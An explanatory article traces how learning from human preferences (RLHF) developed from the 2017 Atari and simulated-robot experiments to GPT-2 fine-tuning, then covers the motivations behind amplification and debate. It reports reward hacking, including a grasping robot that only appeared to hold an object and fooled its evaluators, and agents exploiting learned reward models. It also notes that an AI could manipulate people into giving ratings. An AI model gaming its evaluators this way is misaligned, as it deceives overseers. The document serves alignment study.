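# How Learning from Human Preferences Moved from Simulated Control Tasks to Language Models, 2017–2019

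## What does it mean to learn a task from human preferences?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system on a task whose goal people can recognise but cannot easily write down. People look at two things the system has done and pick the better one. Engineers train a separate neural network, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the system to produce behaviour that the reward model scores highly. Most people know the method from chatbots, since OpenAI said it used RLHF to train ChatGPT, but it took its modern form earlier, in joint work by OpenAI and DeepMind on Atari games and simulated robots.

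### Reinforcement learning and its reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and a reward function returns a number that measures how good the result was. The agent picks its actions using a policy, which in all the work discussed here is a neural network that takes in the state and gives a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over an episode, which is one run from a starting state to an end.

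Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the terms with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, say 65°F. The action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes the training algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more probable, until the heater comes on when the room is cold and goes off when it is warm. Nobody has programmed that rule; it follows from the reward. In symbols, training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

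$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually a little under 1, which makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 today.

The reward for a thermostat is easy to write because a thermometer already measures what the owner wants. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the harder examples of a robot that should clean a table and one that should scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors, and it is not at all clear how to express a properly scrambled egg in camera pixels and joint angles. A designer can write a simple reward that roughly matches the goal, but the agent will maximise that reward even where it differs from what the designer wanted.

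OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives a standard example of an agent exploiting a badly specified reward. The agent steered a boat in the racing game Coast Runners, and its designers wanted it to finish the race as quickly as possible. As DeepMind (2020) later explained, the agent also earned rewards for hitting green blocks along the track, a common trick for making a distant goal easier to learn. Those extra rewards changed which policy was best, and the boat went in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over. The learning algorithm had worked properly, and more training would not have helped, because circling earned more than racing.

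A hand-written reward that works can still take a lot of effort and give a worse result than learning from human preferences. For OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers spent two hours writing a reward to make a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip. The reward multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a weighted sum of terms, including height and backward sliding. The robot did flip, but the researchers considered the flip much less elegant than the one they got by having a person compare pairs of short videos.

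### Asking which of two is better

When people can do a task themselves, engineers can train an agent to imitate recordings of them, or infer a reward from the recordings. Neither method works well for a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one, because a person can hardly operate it. But it is often easier to judge a behavior than to perform it, and most people can recognize a backflip even if they can't do one.

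The most direct way to use such judgments would be for a person to watch the agent and assign the reward at every step. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with a human in place of the reward function. It would take far too much human time, because the systems Christiano and colleagues had in mind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

They put a reward model, which they called a reward predictor, between the person and the agent. Three processes run side by side. In the first, the policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm updates it to earn more reward, which the reward model assigns at each step. In the second, software cuts clips, one to two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour and shows them in pairs to a person, the labeler, who can pick either clip, call a tie, or decline to compare them. Each such judgment is a comparison,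 and the third process keeps refitting the reward model to all the comparisons so far. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) described the purpose as separating learning the goal, which requires a person, from learning the behaviour that achieves it, which does not.

The method saves human work because the labeler judges only a small sample, and the fitted reward model then scores every step of the agent's experience. The backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. At 1.5 seconds a clip, 900 pairs come to 45 minutes of footage, roughly 1% of the total. Christiano and colleagues put the share of behaviour that people judged at under 1% across their experiments, and Leike and colleagues put it at around 0.1%, which suggests that the method cut human work by a factor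 of between a hundred and a thousand. Christiano and colleagues also estimated that the 5,000 comparisons in the Atari experiments took about five hours of labour, or $36 at the US minimum wage, against about $25 for the computing. With the two costs that close, there is little to gain from reducing human time further.

Labelers are asked for comparisons instead of marks out of ten because marks can be inconsistent. One labeler's seven may be another's five, and the same labeler's standard may drift over an afternoon. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks. But reinforcement learning needs a number for each step, and a comparison only shows which of two options is better.

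### The Bradley-Terry formula

The bridge from choices to numbers is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden score and that an item with a higher score wins more often, though not always. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two behaviours, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

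The right-hand form depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same prediction as scores of 102 and 101. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other. Because the comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores, the researchers rescaled the reward model's output to an average of zero and a fixed spread before they trained the policy on it.

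For video clips, the reward model gives a reward to each moment, and a clip's score is the sum of those rewards. The labeler judges a second or two of behaviour as a whole, and fitting the model to many such judgments spreads the credit over the moments inside the clips.

To fit the reward model, engineers need a measure of how wrong its predictions are, known as the loss. For a single comparison, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

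$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{preferred} \succ \text{rejected})$$

Suppose the reward model gives clip A a score of 2 and clip B a score of 1. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is then $e^2 / (e^2 + e^1) \approx 0.73$. If the person picks A, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the person picks B, the loss is $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$. A model that scored the two clips equally would predict a probability of 0.5 and have a loss of about 0.69 either way.

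Training adjusts the network in small steps that lower the loss, and the steps are larger when the model gave the person's choice a lower probability. In the example, if the person agrees with the prediction, the gap between the two scores widens by an amount proportional to 0.27, the probability the model had given to the other outcome. If the person disagrees, the gap narrows by an amount proportional to 0.73. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, so it pulls the scores together. After hundreds or thousands of comparisons, the scores settle where the predicted percentages match, as closely as the network allows, how often people chose one kind of behaviour over another.

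The formula is an approximation that can fail in at least two ways. It puts everything on a single scale, so it cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It also implies that people almost never make mistakes when the gap is large. At a difference of 10, the predicted chance of choosing the lower-scored option is about 1 in 22,000, but a bored labeler hits the wrong key far more often. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the 73% in the example to about 71%.

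### Writing text as a series of actions

The formula applies to anything people can compare, not just video. It can be applied to two pieces of text if there is a policy that produces text, and a language model can serve as that policy.

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the vocabulary of GPT-2, the model OpenAI used in 2019, has 50,257 of them. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "the cat sat on the", a good model gives "mat" and "floor" a fair chance and "of" almost none. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these one-token probabilities:

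$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

To generate text, the software draws a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

A model learns these probabilities during pretraining. Engineers run the network over a very large body of existing writing, much of it from the web, and at each position adjust it to make the token that came next more probable. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, but no labeler takes part, because the right answer is already in the text.

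A pretrained model learns a lot of grammar and many facts this way, but it uses them to continue text plausibly, which is often not what a user wants. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced the name George W. Bush and then loosely related web text, including a deadline under a gambling law and a note on what kind of year 2009 was. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from a pretrained model and aims at something more specific.

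Writing can be treated as reinforcement learning, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The language model is then already a policy, since it gives a probability for each action in a given state. An episode begins with a prompt, such as an article to summarise, and ends when the text is complete and the reward model scores it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) uses this setup. Its policy started as a copy of the pretrained model, and training then shifted the policy's probabilities towards text that people preferred. Lambert prefers to count the entire completion as a single action, because the reward comes only once, for the whole text, but both descriptions fit the same procedure.

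The move from control to text took a little over two years:

- **June 2017.** OpenAI and DeepMind published the work of Christiano and colleagues, which built on earlier research on learning from human ratings and applied it to Atari games and simulated robots of much greater complexity.
- **September 2019.** In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the company announced that it had trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on human comparisons, to continue passages in a given style and to summarise articles and Reddit posts. Labelers now chose the best of four texts, which takes only a small extension of the Bradley-Terry formula.

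## What did the 2017 experiments on Atari games and simulated robots show?

Researchers had trained agents from rankings for several years before 2017, but on small problems and often with a computer program supplying the rankings instead of a person. Christiano and colleagues took several parts of their method from this earlier work.

### Earlier work on learning from preferences

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had an agent show an expert pairs of short runs that started from the same state, and the expert picked the one closer to the behaviour they had in mind. The learner assumed that the expert was comparing each run with an ideal policy, and it searched for the policy that best explained the answers. This search produced the policy directly, without reinforcement learning. The four tasks were balancing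 a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link robot, driving an underpowered car up a hill and keeping a bicycle upright. The expert was a program that already had a good policy for each task.

Wilson and colleagues also found that the choice of which pairs to ask about can matter. On the hill task, the agent needed more than 500 random pairs to learn as much as it did from 50 pairs that software had picked for their expected effect on the learner's beliefs. On the bicycle task, random pairs did about as well as selected ones.

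*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) used rankings of whole runs. The expert, again a program, indicated only whether each new run was better than the best so far. The test problems were the same hill and a simulated cancer treatment in which the policy chooses a drug dose each month for a year. After about 15 rankings, the agent caught up with inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from an expert's own demonstration. So few rankings were enough because the learner assumed that a run's quality is a weighted sum of its features, and only had to find the weights.

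Christiano and colleagues describe the features in this line of work as hand-coded, which is not quite right for *APRIL*. Its software grouped the agent's sensor and motor readings into clusters, and a run's features were the shares of time the agent spent in each cluster.

*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) added a model of the user's mistakes. In this model, the user always ranks two runs correctly if their quality differs by more than some margin. Below that margin, errors become more likely as the runs get closer. The 2017 method's model also makes errors more likely on close comparisons, but it adds a fixed 10% chance of a random answer. With its error model, the 2014 system solved its benchmark problems after only a handful of interactions with the user.

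TAMER, a framework that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, uses ratings instead of rankings. A person watches the agent and rates its actions, a model learns to predict the ratings, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*). The method treats a rating as a judgment of an action's long-run value, so the person has to plan ahead instead of the agent. Other researchers used human ratings directly as the reward, which Christiano and colleagues ruled out because it would take too much human time.

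The 2017 work replaced the weighted sums with neural networks, which for Atari took raw screen images as input. It used people who knew nothing about the algorithm, and it moved from continuous tasks with about four degrees of freedom to robots with dozens. Switching from whole runs to clips also let people make more comparisons per hour. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group did, in less than ten times as much human time. The estimate is partly hypothetical, since no person ranked anything in the *APRIL* experiments.

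### How the system trained

Training started with a policy that acted at random. People first compared clips of its behaviour, 500 pairs for an Atari game and a quarter of all comparisons for a simulated robot. On Atari, the researchers also trained the reward model on these first answers for 200 passes before reinforcement learning began, because the policy might otherwise learn something bad from an untrained reward model and never recover.

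From then on, policy training, clip selection and reward fitting run side by side.

Training the policy was difficult because the reward kept changing as new comparisons came in. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy's action probabilities directly and had worked under changing rewards before.

The Atari experiments used advantage actor-critic (A2C), which trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect from each state. The algorithm makes an action more probable when it turns out better than the estimate and less probable when it turns out worse. The robot experiments used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. Both kept settings that already worked for normal reinforcement learning, except for a bonus for keeping the robot's actions varied, which was adjusted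 because TRPO can explore too little when the reward is changing.

**Choice of clips.** The researchers trained three reward models, each on its own random sample of the comparisons. The models tend to agree about behaviour that the comparisons cover well and to differ about the rest. For each pair shown to a person, software drew ten candidate pairs, had each model predict the person's choice, and favoured the pairs with the widest spread of predictions. If the models give clip A a 90%, a 50% and a 10% chance of being chosen, the person's answer will correct at least one of them, whereas it will probably change little if all three predictions are 90%.

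**Reward fitting.** The policy's reward is the average of the three models' outputs, each rescaled separately. A few thousand comparisons is very little data for a neural network, which may memorize them instead of learning general patterns. To prevent this, the researchers penalized large weights. They held back about 37% of the comparisons from each model as a test set and tuned the penalty to keep the loss on that set between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

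Assuming that 10% of answers are random limits the effect of a wrong label. The predicted probability of any answer then never falls below 5%, so the loss on one comparison never exceeds about 3. Without this assumption, a wrong key press on a pair whose scores differ by 10 would produce a loss of about 10 and pull the two scores together.

People answered fewer questions as training went on. On Atari, the rate of labelling after $T$ frames was roughly proportional to

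$$\frac{5 \times 10^6}{T + 5 \times 10^6}$$

so it halved by 5 million frames and fell to one-eleventh by 50 million. The many early labels give the policy a usable reward from the start. The later ones cover situations that only a better policy reaches, such as the next level of a game. For the same reason the Atari reward models trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, which kept clips of early, clumsy play from outweighing the newer ones.

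Contractors did most of the labelling. They got a sentence or two about each task, and for Atari they first played the game for five minutes. They had instructions to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to judge only what they could see in it. This rule mattered because the two clips usually began from different states, unlike the pairs in Wilson and colleagues' experiments. One agent might already have more lives than the other, and contractors had to ignore that.

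### Results on robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues chose tasks that already had a reward function, hid it from the agent, and used it only to measure success. In the standard robot tasks an episode ends when the robot falls over, which can teach an agent that falling is bad without any human help. The researchers replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about like any other part of the reward. In the Atari games they covered the score with a black rectangle, along with the speedometer in the racing game Enduro and the count of enemy ships in BeamRider.

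The experiments compared training on human labels with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward and with training on synthetic labels, which came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Synthetic labels show how well the method works when the labeler never makes a mistake.

On the eight robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per pair, so the full set took between 35 minutes and an hour. With 1,400 synthetic labels, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest this was because the learned reward was better shaped, meaning that it gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before success. Human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as synthetic ones, depending on the task.

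Ant, a four-legged robot, was an exception, with human labels doing significantly better than synthetic ones. This was apparently because contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The true reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less than the human judgments.

These tasks are an easy test of reward learning. All eight true rewards are simple formulas of quantities such as position and velocity, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler reward model would have been enough. The instructions also came close to stating the formula. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, contractors were told to prefer the clip in which the robot moved farther to the right, and to use height as the tie-breaker. So the robot results show that people can teach an agent a known goal with little effort, but they are weaker evidence about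 goals that nobody can put into words.

The seven Atari games were harder, and results varied even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or come close to reinforcement learning on the true reward. In Seaquest and Qbert, the agents got near that level but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they never reached that level, but they improved a lot and often cleared the first level of Space Invaders.

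Human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. The researchers attribute this to labelling errors, differences between contractors who worked on the same run, and the uneven pace of labelling, which could concentrate labels on one stage of play. In Qbert, the agent trained with human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game can be confusing and hard to judge.

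Human labels did best in Enduro. The player scores by passing other cars, and an agent that starts with random moves almost never passes one, so even the true reward gave it little to learn from. Contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their labels beat one trained with the same algorithm on the true reward. But Christiano and colleagues note that it only did about as well as DQN, a different algorithm, trained on the true reward. The human labels made up for one algorithm's weak exploration, which doesn't show that they are better than the true reward in general.

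The human-label results on these benchmark tasks come from a single run per task, while the synthetic results are averages of five runs for the robots and three for Atari. This matters because training on a learned reward was less stable than training on the true one, and two runs with the same settings can end up far apart. The Hopper curve is irregular because one contractor did not keep to the labelling schedule. For lack of time, one of the researchers labelled two of the robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah. The general finding that people's labels are nearly as good as perfect ones rests on fifteen tasks and looks fairly reliable. The results for any one task, including the successes on Ant and Enduro and the failure on Qbert, might not be repeated in a second run.

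The researchers then tried goals for which no reward function existed. Besides the backflip, they trained a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah to run on one leg, using 800 comparisons in under an hour. They also used about 1,300 comparisons to train an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. The agent kept almost exactly even for much of each episode but got confused when the background changed. The researchers did the labelling themselves. These experiments come closest to the purpose of the method, but the evidence consists of videos because there was no score to grade the behaviours.

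OpenAI also reported a failure in its announcement. A robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators approved, and training reinforced the behavior. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. More labels from the same viewpoint would not have helped, because the labelers misjudged what they saw.

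### Which parts of the method mattered

The researchers also ran an ablation study, removing or changing one part of the method at a time and training again. They used synthetic labels throughout, 700 for each robot task and about 5,500 for each game.

The largest failures came from collecting all the comparisons at the beginning. The reward model then learned only from clips of a random policy and stayed the same while the policy improved. Without examples of good play, it captured only part of the true reward. In Pong it sometimes learned that losing a point is bad but not that winning one is good, so the agent kept the ball in play indefinitely, repeating the same sequence of moves. When comparisons are collected throughout training, labelers see new behaviour as it appears and can mark it down. Christiano and colleagues concluded that in general human feedback has to continue during training.

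On the robot tasks, comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing clips, and matching the results would have taken far more comparisons. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. Labelers needed some time just to understand what was happening in a very short clip, while for longer clips the time they took grew in proportion to the length. The researchers therefore chose the shortest length at which labelers spent most of their time watching the clip rather than working out what was happening.

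The researchers also trained the reward model to predict each clip's exact total reward, instead of which of two clips was better. On the robot tasks, predicting comparisons worked much better, because the size of the rewards varies a lot and makes exact totals hard to predict. On Atari, neither approach was consistently better, because the researchers had already reduced each reward to little more than its sign.

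The researchers used comparisons mainly because they thought people give more consistent comparisons than scores. The ablation does not test this, because its scores came from a program that always gives the exact total. The researchers based their claim about people on what they noticed when they tried both methods, and they published no numbers for it.

Choosing clips by disagreement between the three reward models was not necessary, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. Christiano and colleagues call their measure of disagreement a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be, as Akrour's group had tried to do. One possible problem is that the models disagree most about odd clips that have little to do with playing well.

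### Adding demonstrations

In 2018 a team from DeepMind and OpenAI, including three of the same people, extended the method to harder games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues). The paper addressed two weaknesses of the method. An agent that begins with random moves may never reach the interesting parts of a game, so its clips give people nothing useful to compare. Comparisons also convey information slowly, at a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time. A recording of someone playing the game well helps with both problems.

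They used nine games. Six came from the 2017 experiments, and they left out Space Invaders because they had no recordings of it. The other three, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, are hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge, for instance, the player scores very rarely, so most pairs of clips contain no reward and end in a tie. An expert game tester supplied three to nine recorded episodes per game.

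Instead of A2C they used a version of DQN that can learn from demonstrations. DQN trains a network to estimate, for every possible action, the total future reward that would follow, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. The demonstrations add a second training signal, which pushes the estimate for the expert's action above the estimates for the others. The procedure was as follows:

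1. Train the policy to imitate the demonstrations, then let it play.
2. Have a labeler compare 500 pairs of clips from this play, and fit the reward model to the answers.
3. Train the policy on the demonstrations again, this time with rewards from the reward model.
4. Repeat 500 times: train the policy for 100,000 steps on the current reward model, collect new comparisons, and refit the reward model.

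The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons, and shorter ones used 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. Most labels were synthetic, which allowed three runs of each experiment. Contractors supplied the labels in a smaller set of runs. In some experiments the software also added comparisons automatically by pairing clips of the imitating policy with clips from the demonstrations and marking the demonstration as better.

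Combining preferences with demonstrations beat pure imitation in most games. Ibarz and colleagues report seven of nine in their summary, but in their detailed results they name Private Eye as the only exception. In six games the gain held even with the fewest labels. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, and without them the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Enduro, however, demonstrations made the agent worse because the expert played rather poorly.

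The researchers also compared their agents trained without demonstrations to the 2017 agents. The table also includes the tester's average score. The 2017 scores appear to come from synthetic labels, as the 2018 scores do.

| Game | 2017 agent (A2C), 5,500 labels | 2018 agent (DQN), 6,800 labels | Human demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 10,000 | 3,000 | 16,204 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 | 38 |
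| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 | 641 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 | −8 |
| Q*bert | 13,000 | 5,800 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 | 74,374 |

The two sets of agents learned their rewards in nearly the same way, so most of the difference between them probably comes from the algorithm that trained the policy. In Enduro, changing that algorithm raised the result from no score to superhuman play. Ibarz and colleagues also claim superhuman play in Pong, but the human demonstrator was weak at that game, losing by eight points on average.

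Both Seaquest agents' scores were under 2% of the tester's. The player commands a submarine that has to surface for air, and the 2018 agents never learned to surface because they earned more by staying down and shooting than they lost to the small penalty at the end of a game. Training on comparisons is part of the cause. When a labeler always prefers the higher-scoring clip, a choice between 10 points and 11 produces the same label as a choice between 10 and 100. To learn that one event is worth far more than another, the reward model needs pairs that link the two through rewards of intermediate size, and its training data may not include them.

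Human labels did worse here than in 2017. They beat synthetic labels only in Beamrider, were about as good in most games, and were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Labelling mistakes explain only part of the poorer results. The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs, which is close to the rate the method assumes. Synthetic labels with that much noise seriously hurt performance only in Montezuma's Revenge.

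The rest comes from contractors' ideas about good play. In Pong and Breakout, they valued hitting the ball over scoring points, and the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they punished deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. This kind of shaping had helped in Enduro and Ant in 2017, so it can evidently help or hurt, and it is hard to know in advance which.

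Ibarz and colleagues also dropped the three-model ensemble and picked clips at random, because selecting clips by disagreement had not improved results and had slowed reward model updates. This agrees with the 2017 ablations.

Their most important experiment concerned reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend, like the boat in Coast Runners. They froze the reward model from the end of a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In principle this should have been easier than the original training, because the new agent had a finished reward model from the start. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original one in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training went on, the reward model's score for the agent kept rising while the game score collapsed.

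In the case of the endless rallies in Pong, the reward model had learned only from random play, so its gaps were easy to explain. In the 2018 experiment, the model had learned from comparisons throughout a successful run, but it still broke down when a new policy trained against it. One weakness was that the learned reward followed the true one closely over 1,000 steps but only loosely over 25. In some games, an agent can exploit a reward that comes at slightly the wrong moment.

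When comparisons continued during training, Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary episodes of reward hacking. The game score dipped while the learned reward rose, especially when labels were noisy, until new comparisons corrected the reward model. They concluded that online feedback effectively prevents reward hacking in Atari games. But most of their labels were synthetic, generated from the true score, so behaviour that only looked good could not earn better labels. A person can correct a loophole only after noticing that something is wrong with the behaviour. The evaluators of the grasping robot did not notice, and the contractors who rewarded every hit in Pong and Breakout helped create the loophole.

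## Why did the researchers want to move to language?

The 2017 method works for any behaviour that people can compare, so the researchers could have gone on to harder games or physical robots. OpenAI chose text, mainly because of an argument about how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. No single paper lays out the whole argument. Its steps appear in papers and essays that a small, overlapping group of researchers wrote, most of them between 2016 and 2019:

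1. People may build advanced AI with techniques that already exist, so research on making it safe should start with those techniques.
2. The simplest workable way to make such a system do what people want is to have people evaluate its actions and train it on the evaluations.
3. People stop being reliable judges once the system's work is too hard for them to assess, so AI has to help with the judging.
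4. That help takes the form of questions, answers and arguments, which people exchange in natural language, meaning ordinary human language such as English.
5. People also express complicated values in language.

### Starting from known techniques

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, argued for the starting point in a November 2016 essay, before he worked full-time at OpenAI. He called artificial general intelligence (AGI) "prosaic" if it could replicate human behaviour without a fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. Such a system would use the machine learning methods of the time, with more computing power and data. Prosaic alignment is research on getting such a system to do what people want.

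Christiano thought researchers would gain little by waiting until the system existed and they knew its design. Suppose the unknown details could turn out in several ways, and the most likely has probability $p$. A researcher who prepares for that one has a chance $p$ of doing useful work. Knowing the details in advance would raise that chance to 1, making the work at most $1/p$ times as valuable. If $p$ is one in four, that is at most four times as valuable, which is no reason to do nothing in the meantime. He also expected an alignment method to depend only weakly on most details, such as the network's architecture.

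He put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%, which he considered enough to make it the largest focus of alignment research. Even if researchers found some new principle of intelligence, he thought the resulting system would probably still use many of the same techniques. He also thought prosaic AGI was more likely if powerful AI arrived soon, which is when early alignment work matters most. He guessed that an hour of this work might be ten times as valuable if powerful AI came within 15 years as if it came later.

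Christiano warned of an organisation run by reinforcement-learning agents that maximise its profit. If the agents were very capable, it might sell goods more cheaply than its human competitors, but it might also influence governments or extort people. Its owners would benefit only as long as they controlled the hardware and the reward. He complained that engineers could train an agent on a reward that a computer can easily calculate, but had no way to train one on what people want. Nobody knew how to write code for the existing alignment proposals.

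Christiano's argument in the 2016 essay does not concern language. He expected engineers to train superhuman prosaic AGI by reinforcement learning, and his examples were game-playing systems and a profit-seeking organisation. Taken alone, the essay fits the Atari and robot experiments of 2017 better than it fits GPT-2.

### Training on people's evaluations

Christiano (2023) wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he had believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible strategies for alignment have people evaluate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and then train the model to produce actions that score well. He contrasted this with trying to formally define human values, or properties such as having little impact on the world.

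Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed much the same strategy in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda for DeepMind. They assumed that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, much as image classifiers learn to tell cats from dogs although nobody has formally defined the difference. They also assumed that, for many tasks, people can evaluate outcomes more easily than produce them.

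Checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can take as much work as finding it. In such cases, Leike and colleagues would ask the system to explain its answer, since people can usually check an explanation more easily than they can come up with one. They also drew an analogy with computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a large network exactly once can take an enormous amount of computing with any known method, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Most computer scientists believe that no quick method of finding such a trip exists, and the DeepMind researchers took that as support for their assumption that evaluating is often easier.

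### Tasks that people cannot judge

Training on human evaluations fails when people can't tell which outcome is better. In 2017, people misjudged the grasping robot because of a camera angle, and other tasks are much harder to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the examples of setting economic policy, advancing science and managing the security of a large computer network. It describes such tasks as "beyond human scale", because one person can neither do them nor take in enough information to judge how well someone else does them.

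In some of these cases, the outcome would eventually show who was right. A government could look at economic growth several years after a decision, but a system that learned from such results would get very little feedback. In practice, engineers train systems on something they can measure now instead of the real goal. The amplification paper gives the example of a system that maximises how satisfied users say they are. Reported satisfaction may be a reasonable sign that a system is good for society, but a system trained hard to raise it could learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings.

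The researchers wanted AI to help the judge make better judgments, because more labels of the same kind would not solve this problem. In 2018 they published three ways of providing that help: amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling.

### Amplification

In amplification, a person answers a hard question by breaking it into easier ones, and an AI system answers those. The system then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes it a better helper for the next question. Training has four parts, which run at the same time:

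1. A person receives a question and asks the AI system several subquestions, one after another. After seeing the replies, the person writes a final answer.
2. A second model learns to imitate the person's part, which is choosing subquestions and combining the replies.
3. This imitator takes the person's place and answers many more questions with the system's help.
4. The system trains on those questions and answers, so that it learns to produce in one go what previously took several steps.

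Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei illustrate this with a choice between two designs for a city's public transport. An AI system that imitated human judgments might judge badly, and one that learned from long-term results would have to wait ten years for each result. With amplification, the person can ask which design is more useful, which costs more in total and what could go wrong with each. The cost question can be split into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Estimating the construction cost involves finding comparable projects and estimating how this one differs. When combining the answers, the person decides how much disruption a cheaper design is worth. The AI system learns these value judgments together with the facts.

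At first the system answers at random, so the person does all the work and can handle only simple questions. Once the system has learned those, the person can build slightly harder answers out of them, and so on. If each question leads to three subquestions and the system learns perfectly, the number of human steps that an answer stands for after $n$ rounds is

$$T_n = 1 + 3\,T_{n-1}, \qquad T_0 = 1$$

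which comes to 88,573 after ten rounds. No person does all those steps, because the system has learned to do most of them. The help doesn't have to be efficient either. If ten copies of the system working together do only 10% better than one copy, the difference still gives the system something to learn from.

The scheme depends on people being able to divide difficult tasks into easier parts. Christiano and colleagues thought people probably could, because human organisations often do much better than individuals. But they acknowledged that their experiments, in which a program divided small algorithmic problems, provided no evidence about real tasks.

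### Debate

While trying to understand amplification better, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) found a competitive form of help, which they described in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems see the same question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which system said the most true and useful things. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

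In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. The person leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They stop when one side no longer expects to change the person's mind. Alice can't win by switching to Hawaii, because Bob has already given a better answer than Alaska. She does best to open with the destination that holds up against every objection, even though the person will hear only a few of them.

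The same mechanism can settle questions that would take a judge far too long to work through. Suppose Alice has to state how many primes there are below a million and how many lie in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

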